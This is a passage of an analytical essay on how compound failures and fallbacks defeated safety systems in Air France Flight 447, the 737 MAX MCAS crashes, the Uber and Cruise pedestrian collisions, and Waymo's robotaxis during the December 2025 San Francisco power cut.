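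The copilot's first nose-up inputs set off the stall warning, but it sounded for less than a second, then for less than half a second. The BEA calculated that it should have continued for about two seconds more and then sounded again. Ice had probably made all three Mach values abnormally low. This would have raised the warning's angle-of-attack threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the aircraft's actual angle, and silenced the warning. The monitoring copilot asked "what is that?", perhaps because he had heard only a fragment.

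The warning also depended on speed in another way. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat every angle-of-attack reading as invalid, and the warning cannot sound. The sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle properly, and without this rule they could cause false alarms. An airliner can't normally fly at 60 knots, so a reading that low usually means the sensors have nothing useful to measure.

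Flight 447 was still moving fast when its measured speeds fell below 60 knots. Its nose was about 15 degrees up, but it was falling so steeply that its angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees. The ice had gone from the probes, but air now struck them at such an angle that they measured far too low a speed. The last recorded values were a ground speed of 107 knots and a descent rate of nearly 11,000 feet a minute, which together correspond to roughly 150 knots along the flight path. According to Flying magazine, the investigators said that flight tests never reach such an extreme angle of attack.

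As a result, the stall warning stopped when the copilot pulled the nose up, which deepened the stall, and returned when he lowered it, as a pilot must do to recover. Lowering the nose decreased the angle of attack, and the warning returned as the measured speeds rose above 60 knots. It started again ten times after 2:11:45, and on at least two of these occasions he appears to have responded by pulling up.

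This reversal does not fully explain the crash. The crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning, and the BEA considers that it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned. Still, the intermittent warning may have made it much harder for the captain, who had missed the beginning, to work out what was happening.

The *flight directors* may have done more harm, because they gave bad guidance while recovery was still possible. These are crossbars on each pilot's main display that show how to steer. They need two valid speed sources, so they disappeared when the speeds disagreed and returned automatically when two agreed. Automatic return would save the crew some work after a short interruption in level flight. On Flight 447 the crossbars first came back at 2:10:17, for four seconds, in a mode for capturing the cruise altitude. When they returned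 at 2:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, roughly what the aircraft was already doing. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 the target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The crossbars therefore indicated a climb for most of the continuous stall warning. The BEA thinks the copilot probably tried to follow them, and questions whether they should return automatically.

### How two manageable problems became one crash

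Each problem alone had a workable response. A crew that loses its speed readings in level flight can hold the aircraft's pitch and power until the ice melts. Under normal law, the computers prevent a stall if the crew raises the nose too far.

On Flight 447, the lost speeds removed the stall protection, cut short the first warning, and brought the flight directors back during a climb. The stall then produced false speeds, which silenced the warning. The delivery robot's loose cable and its encounter with the glass coincided by chance, but here the loss of valid speeds made a stall more likely, and the stall made the speeds invalid again. The product baseline, which assumes the two problems are independent, would badly underestimate the risk.

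The crew was also a shared weak point. The BEA explains that the aircraft's safety model relied on pilots first to keep control of the flight path, and then to diagnose the failure and find the right procedure. Pilots who have lost all understanding of the situation may be unable to do either. The BEA calls this a common failure mode, meaning that one cause defeats several defences at once. A designer who counted controlling the aircraft and following the procedure as independent safeguards would greatly underestimate how often they fail together.

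### The airspeed losses that ended safely

Other A330s had lost their airspeed readings before Flight 447. Between February 2005 and March 2009, airlines reported to Airbus 16 incidents in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes of an A330 or its sister model, the A340, in cruise. The BEA also studied 13 losses of airspeed readings on these models for which it could obtain crew reports and recorded data. The two sets may overlap.

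| | The 13 other events | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulence | All 13 | Yes |
| Autopilot disconnected | All 13 | Yes |
| Alternate law | All 13, one of them temporarily | Yes |
| Stall warning | 9 | Yes |
| Crew applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure | None, on the available evidence | No |
| Longest loss of valid speed data | 3 minutes 20 seconds | About 1 minute, before the stall |
| Aircraft left its safe flight envelope | None | Yes |

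Most of the problems that contributed to the crash therefore also occurred on flights that landed safely, and at least one crew went without valid speed data for longer than Flight 447's did. These crews mostly held their cruise attitude or descended a little. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings. Flight 447 differed in its long series of nose-up inputs, which made the other problems interact. Counting the problems would not have distinguished it from the other flights.

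The closest precedent was a 2003 incident involving an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, which the BEA left out of the 13 because there was no crew report. At least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled the nose up, and the stall warning sounded several times. In response, the pilots pushed the nose down hard. Over four minutes, the forces on board ranged from nearly twice normal weight to slightly less than weightlessness, yet the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

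Safe landings can also hide a fallback that doesn't work. Airbus classified a sudden loss of several airspeed readings as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity, assuming that crews would have trained in the procedure. None of the 13 crews appears to have used it. Because the aircraft stayed close to their flight paths anyway, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators did not recognise that the repeated failure to use the procedure was a risk. On two of the flights, the crew re-engaged the autopilot when two of the airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong, so even comparing the sensors did not detect the error.

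Incident reports help estimate how often a loss of airspeed data leads to a crash, because they include flights that accident files leave out. One crash against 16 reported incidents gives a rate of about 6%, and the true rate was probably lower, since crews and airlines don't report every brief loss of data. A reader who knew only about the crash could easily overestimate the danger of iced probes.

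The same selection makes compound failures overrepresented in accident records. Suppose 1,000 flights lose only their airspeed data and one crashes, while another 20 lose the data and also have a second problem, and two of those crash. Compound failures then account for two of the three crashes but only about 2% of the events. They are much more dangerous in this invented example, with a crash rate of 10% against 0.1%. But nobody could calculate either rate from the accident files, because the files would omit the flights that ended safely, including 18 with compound failures.

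Differences in how thoroughly events are investigated add to the distortion. French investigators spent three years on Flight 447 and identified many contributing conditions. Investigators rarely have a cockpit voice recording for a flight that landed safely, and the BEA complains that imprecise crew reports often make incidents difficult to analyse. A thoroughly investigated event will tend to seem to have more causes than one recorded only on a short form, even if the same number of things went wrong.

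### Wrong readings that nobody flags

The A330's computers at least detected that their speed readings were bad. For comparison, the BEA reviews a 1996 accident in which maintenance staff had left tape over the pressure sensors of an Aeroperu Boeing 757. Immediately after take-off the pilots noticed that their speed and altitude displays were changing abnormally, and they decided to return to the airport. During the descent they received overspeed and stall warnings at the same time. They relied on altitudes from an air traffic controller, not realising that these came from their own aircraft's false readings. The aircraft hit the sea about half an hour after take-off.

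Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when software acts on a false reading. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high in manual flight. The original version used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS moved the tail surface to lower the nose. The pilots countered it more than 20 times, but the software could act again after each correction, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, a false reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

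The A330's automation stopped acting when its data became inconsistent, whereas MCAS kept acting because it didn't compare its sensor with the one on the other side of the nose. No input to the software was missing or unanticipated. It received a high angle-of-attack reading and gave the response its designers had specified. Neither MCAS crash required a second failed sensor or unusual weather, so MCAS is an exception to the idea that disasters need compound failures. In the cockpit, though, the same false reading also set off a stall warning and disturbed the airspeed and altitude displays.

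Even in this case, the accident file does not include a flight that landed safely. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using and continued to Jakarta.

### Repairs and evidence that they work

Airbus and regulators had been trying to make Pitot probes more resistant to ice since well before Flight 447. Regulators approved the probes under a European standard that tested them in supercooled water, up to 30,000 feet and down to −40°C. Airbus set stricter tests that included ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition an aircraft might encounter. All 13 events that the BEA studied happened above the standard's altitude limit, between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, and 12 of them were also below its temperature limit.

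A newer model of probe was available before the crash, and tests in February 2009 showed that it performed better in ice. In March, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decided not to require airlines to switch to it. Air France nevertheless began replacing its probes, and its first modified aircraft was ready on 30 May, two days before Flight 447 crashed. Later that summer, EASA ordered airlines to replace the older type, and in 2015 it added ice crystals to its certification standard.

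The BEA made 41 recommendations, several of them about training. It wanted pilots to practise manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider an angle-of-attack display. Europe and the United States have since required airline pilots to train in preventing and recovering from a loss of control. As Flying reported, the investigators also recommended reviewing how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds. On a pilots' forum, Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) discussed a European certification rule that already seemed to address this. It requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack falls back to about the value that triggered it. This would prevent the reversal that occurred on Flight 447, but new certification rules don't automatically apply to aircraft that regulators have already approved.

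Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and US airlines could fly it again from late 2020. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It moves the tail only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Comparing the sensors lets the software flag a wrong reading and leave the task to the crew, much as the A330's software does.

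Crash records are a poor way to measure the effect of either set of repairs. If the risk of a crash after an airspeed loss had stayed at one in 17, 20 safe outcomes in a row would still have a 30% chance of happening. That chance falls below 5% only after about 50 in a row. Direct tests are more informative for software, because engineers can feed the revised MCAS a false angle in a simulator and confirm that it does nothing. Simulators are less useful for testing a fallback that depends on people. Pilots who arrive for a session on unreliable airspeed already know roughly what will go wrong, and the BEA points out that this removes the startle effect they would have to overcome on a real flight.

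## The Uber collision in Tempe and the Cruise collision in San Francisco

The computers on Flight 447 acted on a small set of well-defined readings. A driverless car also has to work out what the objects around it are and where they will go next, so it can lose information about an object even after its sensors have detected it. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman whom its sensors had detected 5.6 seconds earlier. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi lost track of a woman just before hitting her. It then dragged her 20 feet in a manoeuvre that its designers had intended as a safety measure.

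### Tempe: detected but never recognised

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber's driving software controlled the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US federal accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's own data. The car had radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

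The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and most classes came with a typical goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually continue along that lane. The software predicted an object's path from this goal and the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. If the classification changed, the software stopped using that history and treated the object as new. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

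A person walking beside a bicycle is hard to classify, and the label kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
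| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software kept a label long enough to build up some history, it predicted that the woman would move along the road, because vehicles and bicycles usually do, but she was walking across it. A steadier label would therefore not have helped if it was wrong. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

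Uber's system never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because she was not at a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her observed movement, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

No sensor reading was missing in Tempe, but the software lost input each time it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. The people who ran Uber's operator training had partly anticipated the situation, although the prediction software did not cover it. They trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, including some who crossed away from crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road.

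### Design choices that made sense separately

The NTSB does not give Uber's reasons for discarding the tracking history, but one possible reason is that a sensor that reports first a vehicle and then a bicycle may have detected two different objects. The first object's movements would then be a poor guide to the second's. Goals also have an obvious use, because a car would brake constantly if it predicted that every pedestrian at the kerb was about to step out.

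Uber said it delayed emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false alarms, but they illustrate the danger of stopping suddenly in traffic.

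After that one second, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, because Uber relied on the operator in such cases. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the one-second delay mattered less than Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 73 feet away and travelling at 43 mph. Immediate braking at 0.71 g would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph. But under Uber's limit the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, so even without the delay it would have hit her at about 35 mph. Neither the delay nor the limit would have mattered if the software had predicted her path a few seconds earlier.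 At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away, and steady braking at less than 0.3 g would have stopped it in time.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo both considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritise if both systems sent it commands. These problems were real, but Uber's replacement was less capable in some respects than Volvo's system.

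Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them, usually because braking gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. A British research centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a test track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

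### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last long glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

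The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that seldom fails. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

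Automation complacency makes a human supervisor an awkward fallback, because the better the automation works, the less attentive the supervisor is likely to be. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave the operators a tablet that made it easier to record events, and cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars. The change was a reasonable way to deal with the paperwork, but it also removed a second person who could watch the road and might have objected to the operator's phone use.

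Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked videos of the operator in the Tempe collision. Infrequent checks over less than a year had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager.

Uber's engineers could justify weak emergency braking because an operator was there to intervene, and its managers could defend using only one operator because the car drove well on most days. Each safeguard could therefore look optional as long as people assumed that the others worked.

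### San Francisco: a pedestrian thrown into the lane

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), commissioned two reviews of its collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reviews with a California regulator after removing confidential details from Exponent's. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its review contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not examine the company's wider safety practices.

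This does not make the timings unreliable. The NTSB also depended on Uber for much of its data, and representatives of Uber and Volvo sat in the group that produced the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical background to its findings on Tempe. But the NTSB chose its own questions. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is the nearest equivalent for San Francisco. It combines the two reviews into one timeline and draws harsher conclusions from it.

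At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, the robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off, and a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

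The Cruise robotaxi had been tracking the woman correctly for 35 seconds. Its software checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would collide with each other. Its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before it happened. Within a second after the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's tracking of her became intermittent. She landed face down about 21 feet in front of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software began to brake only in the last quarter of a second before impact, in response to an obstacle it had not identified, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

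Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had requested braking by the time she landed. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first impact. These statements are hard to reconcile, since that impact, with the Nissan, came more than two seconds before she landed. Koopman concludes that the car had time to stop. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because people typically need two or three seconds to start braking for an unexpected hazard at night.

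Koopman also criticises what the robotaxi did before the Nissan hit the woman. While she was crossing the robotaxi's lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. She was, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Slower driving would also have left a larger safety margin for an event nobody had predicted.

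### How the robotaxi misjudged the impact

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later it started to move again. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Exponent traced this second movement to the software that responds to collisions. The software estimated how serious a collision was partly from the location of the impact, which it inferred from the object's last available position. Just before impact, the woman was so low and so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, remained in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over in the outermost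 lane after a side impact.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabeled that lane's edge, so the software didn't treat its position as a place to stop.

The designers had anticipated that the car might not know what it had hit, so the software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. Exponent found that, because of this, the intermittent classification did not contribute to the dragging. But the designers had not protected the response against a wrong location, and nothing flagged the location as doubtful.

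The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver could decide to stop without knowing exactly where the person was.

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the Cruise collision. Koopman instead describes the problem as a functional insufficiency, which ISO's standard on the safety of the intended functionality addresses.

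### When pulling over is the wrong fallback

Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback. A car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a crash behind it or block an ambulance, and Cruise had already clashed with the city over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews. The industry calls this kind of stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman objects that the name overstates how safe the stop is, because the definition requires only that the car stop in a stable way to reduce the risk of a crash. Stopping there, or driving there, may not be the least dangerous option.

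Cruise based its fallbacks on how well the car could still drive. After a moderately serious malfunction, it would pull over at the side of the road. After a total loss of its main driving system, it would stop quickly in its lane. This approach is sensible if the malfunction is the main danger, but a car in full working order can still be unsafe to move, for example because a person is underneath it.

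A mistaken diagnosis ended the dragging, and by chance it triggered a better response than the correct readings had. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian* quotes Quinn Emanuel's explanation that the car could have moved as much as 100 feet. Its left rear wheel was spinning on the woman's leg at a different speed from the other wheels, and a diagnostic program misidentified this as a failed wheel speed sensor. The car's fallback for that fault was to stop.

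According to Koopman's timeline, remote staff at an assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, too late to intervene before it began pulling over. He argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move. Stopping to ask for help can also cause problems, as it did with Waymo's cars during a later power cut in San Francisco, but in this case a few seconds would have been enough for someone to watch the video.

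A simpler rule might also have worked. The software already treated anything it hit that wasn't a motor vehicle as a possible person, so Cruise could have made the car stay still after every such contact, regardless of which side of the car was hit. The car would then sometimes have blocked a lane after brushing against a traffic cone. Nobody has published figures on how often that would happen, so it is hard to say how disruptive the rule would have been.

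### What if only one condition had been present?

Neither collision can be repeated with only one condition present, so the answers rely mostly on inference. The table shows each condition separately, assuming everything else worked as intended.

| Only this condition | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Tempe:** software that can't predict the pedestrian's path | An attentive operator avoids her or hits her more slowly | The NTSB's finding |
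| **Tempe:** an operator looking at her phone | Usually nothing | Observed earlier on the same trip |
| **Tempe:** delayed and limited emergency braking | Nothing, because the car brakes early and gently | Inference |
| **San Francisco:** a pedestrian thrown into the lane | The car may still hit her, but then stays where it is | Inference from Exponent's analysis |
| **San Francisco:** a frontal impact recorded as a side impact | The car stays where it is, because it is already in the outermost lane | Inference from Exponent's analysis |
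| **San Francisco:** the wrong label on the map | Nothing until the car has some reason to pull over | Inference |

None of the conditions in Tempe was likely to be fatal by itself, and the evidence for this is best for the operator's distraction. About 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Removing any one of several conditions might have saved the pedestrian's life. Volvo's simulation supports this most clearly, because it added one safeguard and left the operator inattentive.

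The San Francisco collision is different because the first condition was already very harmful. The Nissan and then the robotaxi would probably have injured the woman badly even if the software had located the impact correctly. If success means avoiding a collision, the compound case is no worse than the single one, because a collision happens in both. The extra harm counts only if the measure includes what happened after the impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged that the pull-over increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some.

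The two conditions in San Francisco were also connected, because the unanticipated event caused the loss of information. The Nissan threw the woman to the ground just in front of the car, where she was hidden from the lidar. Treating the two conditions as independent would make the combination look much rarer than it is, as with the lost speeds and the stall on Flight 447. The wrong map label, though, seems to have been a coincidence.

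Quinn Emanuel attributed the collision to the Nissan's driver, without whom it would not have happened. Koopman accepts this as narrowly true but points out that robotaxis must expect other people to drive badly. He imagines the woman noticing the Nissan and running back into the robotaxi's lane, where the robotaxi would have faced a similar emergency without anyone hitting her first.

### What the companies changed

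Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed nine months later with different software. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when that could only reduce the severity of a crash. Uber also let braking build up four times as fast. By the same rough calculation, the faster build-up and the removal of the delay would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph, even if the software had still recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds ahead.

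Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber had solved the incompatibility by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking commands took priority. Each car again had two people in it, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber reran the Tempe data through software from September 2018. It reported that the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash. The new software also contained other changes, so the test cannot show which changes mattered. Uber also said that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which is weak evidence about a road where cars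 travel at 45 mph.

Cruise was slower to act. The day after the collision, its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the event an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided against grounding the fleet. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video without pointing out what happened in it, and that connection problems had probably disrupted several showings. Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days after the suspension.

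In November, Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its vehicles. In the recall notice, as quoted by NHTSA, it warned that the car might wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. Unlike a worn brake, a wrong rule is present in every car that runs the same software. In a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise said it had developed an update to fix the problem and installed it in its supervised test cars.

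According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that without the update, its cars might have had a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance would be about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. The collision was therefore rare but not very surprising, and a larger fleet would have had another like it.

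Neither company stayed in the business long enough to show how well its changes worked on the road. Uber's sale of its self-driving division to Aurora closed in early 2021, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without a similar collision to be 95% confident that the rate of such collisions was below one per 10 million miles.

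## Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

All 950 of Cruise's cars had the same defect, but only one had the rare accident that exposed it. In San Francisco, a single problem affected hundreds of Waymo's cars within a few hours on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, and robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, where some blocked buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

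A dark traffic light is a missing input, but Waymo's designers had planned for it. The cars had a rule for it and a fallback for doubtful cases, and both had worked before. The trouble came when too many cars needed the fallback at the same time.

### A rule for one dark light

Waymo (2026) described the rule in written answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns to go. In some cases, a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for an answer. The assistants send advice but don't drive the car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the car typically carries on by itself after receiving the advice.

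Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Its lawyer told the California Public Utilities Commission in January that the checks had worked in smaller outages, according to the commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026). This is easy to believe, because if a storm knocks out one traffic light, only a few cars request help. Someone answers each of them promptly, so they pause only briefly at a junction where a mistake could cause a crash.

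One passenger's account suggests that a junction's difficulty affected whether a car stopped. Michele Riva told Fortune (2025) that his car kept moving through a quieter part of the city during the outage, even with people crossing the street. It then stopped in front of a very busy junction where the traffic lights were out.

### How the queue grew

As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten remote assistants each take a minute on average to answer a request, so together they can answer 10 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send 6 a minute, so any queue soon clears. If the requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of less than two seconds.

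Then the lights go out across the city and the cars send 15 requests a minute. The queue now grows by 5 a minute. A new request has to wait for all the earlier ones, and the staff clear 10 a minute, so after t minutes the wait is

(15 − 10) × t / 10 = t/2 minutes

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 50 | 5 minutes |
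| 20 | 100 | 10 minutes |

Requests have risen to two and a half times their earlier rate, but the wait has gone from a couple of seconds to ten minutes and is still growing. Even if requests fell back to 6 a minute now, the queue would shrink by only 4 a minute and take another 25 minutes to clear.

The real queue may have grown faster as it got longer, because cars waiting at junctions cause traffic jams, and cars in traffic jams need help. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. If every 20 waiting cars caused one more request a minute, the queue would hold about 170 requests after 20 minutes instead of 100, and a new request would wait 17 minutes.

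A small staff can serve many cars efficiently as long as the cars need help at different times. At 6 requests a minute, the staff would expect 120 in 20 minutes, and rarely more than 150 if the requests were independent. The power cut in the example produces 300, which would almost never happen with independent requests. A company that planned its staffing from ordinary days, or even from small outages, could therefore have enough staff for years and still have far too few in a large power cut.

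Waymo hasn't published how many remote assistants were on duty on the evening of the power cut or how many requests they received, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real queue. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Its national fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the outage.

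Cars with a person in the driver's seat don't share a fallback in this way. Tesla told the commission that its California cars, which still had human drivers, completed their rides without interruption.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo's written answers give its account of the timeline. The city's account comes mainly from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency (SFMTA) filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. The San Francisco Chronicle also obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive and reported on them in a story carried by Mass Transit (2026).

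| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for a call near Natoma and 7th Streets; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
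| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the car near Grant Avenue |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

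According to Waymo, its cars had no notable problems in the first few hours. The city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the March hearing that problems began almost immediately. The car at the substation and the dispatchers' calls to Waymo, which started at about 3 pm, support her account. A few early problems wouldn't contradict Waymo's claim that requests surged at 5 pm, but they suggest that the surge was not the only cause.

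Waymo's cars were still on the streets after the company suspended its service. A car that stops taking passengers still has to reach a depot or park, and in a blacked-out area it may have to cross several more dark junctions on the way. This may be why the city's reports peaked after the suspension.

The next fallback was a telephone hotline for police, fire and ambulance crews. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. SFMTA believes they spent most of this time on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests for remote assistance.

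The dispatchers also had about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. With the remote staff and the hotline overloaded, people in the street had to deal with some of the cars themselves. Carroll complained that her city's emergency crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance.

### Counting the stopped cars

Waymo at first refused to give the number of stoppages. At the commission's conference on 9 January, Judge Robert Mason asked whether the total alone, such as 75 vehicles, would be confidential. Waymo's lawyer said it would, because competitors could combine it with a map of the traffic lights that had lost power to work out how the company used its fleet. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily published the total.

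| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals that the cars crossed | More than 7,000 | Company |
| Cars that drove in the affected area, noon to 11 pm | 829 | Company |
| Stops of two minutes or longer in that area and period | 1,593 | Company |
| Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | Over 96% | Company |
| Cars that people had to retrieve | At least 63 | City hearing |
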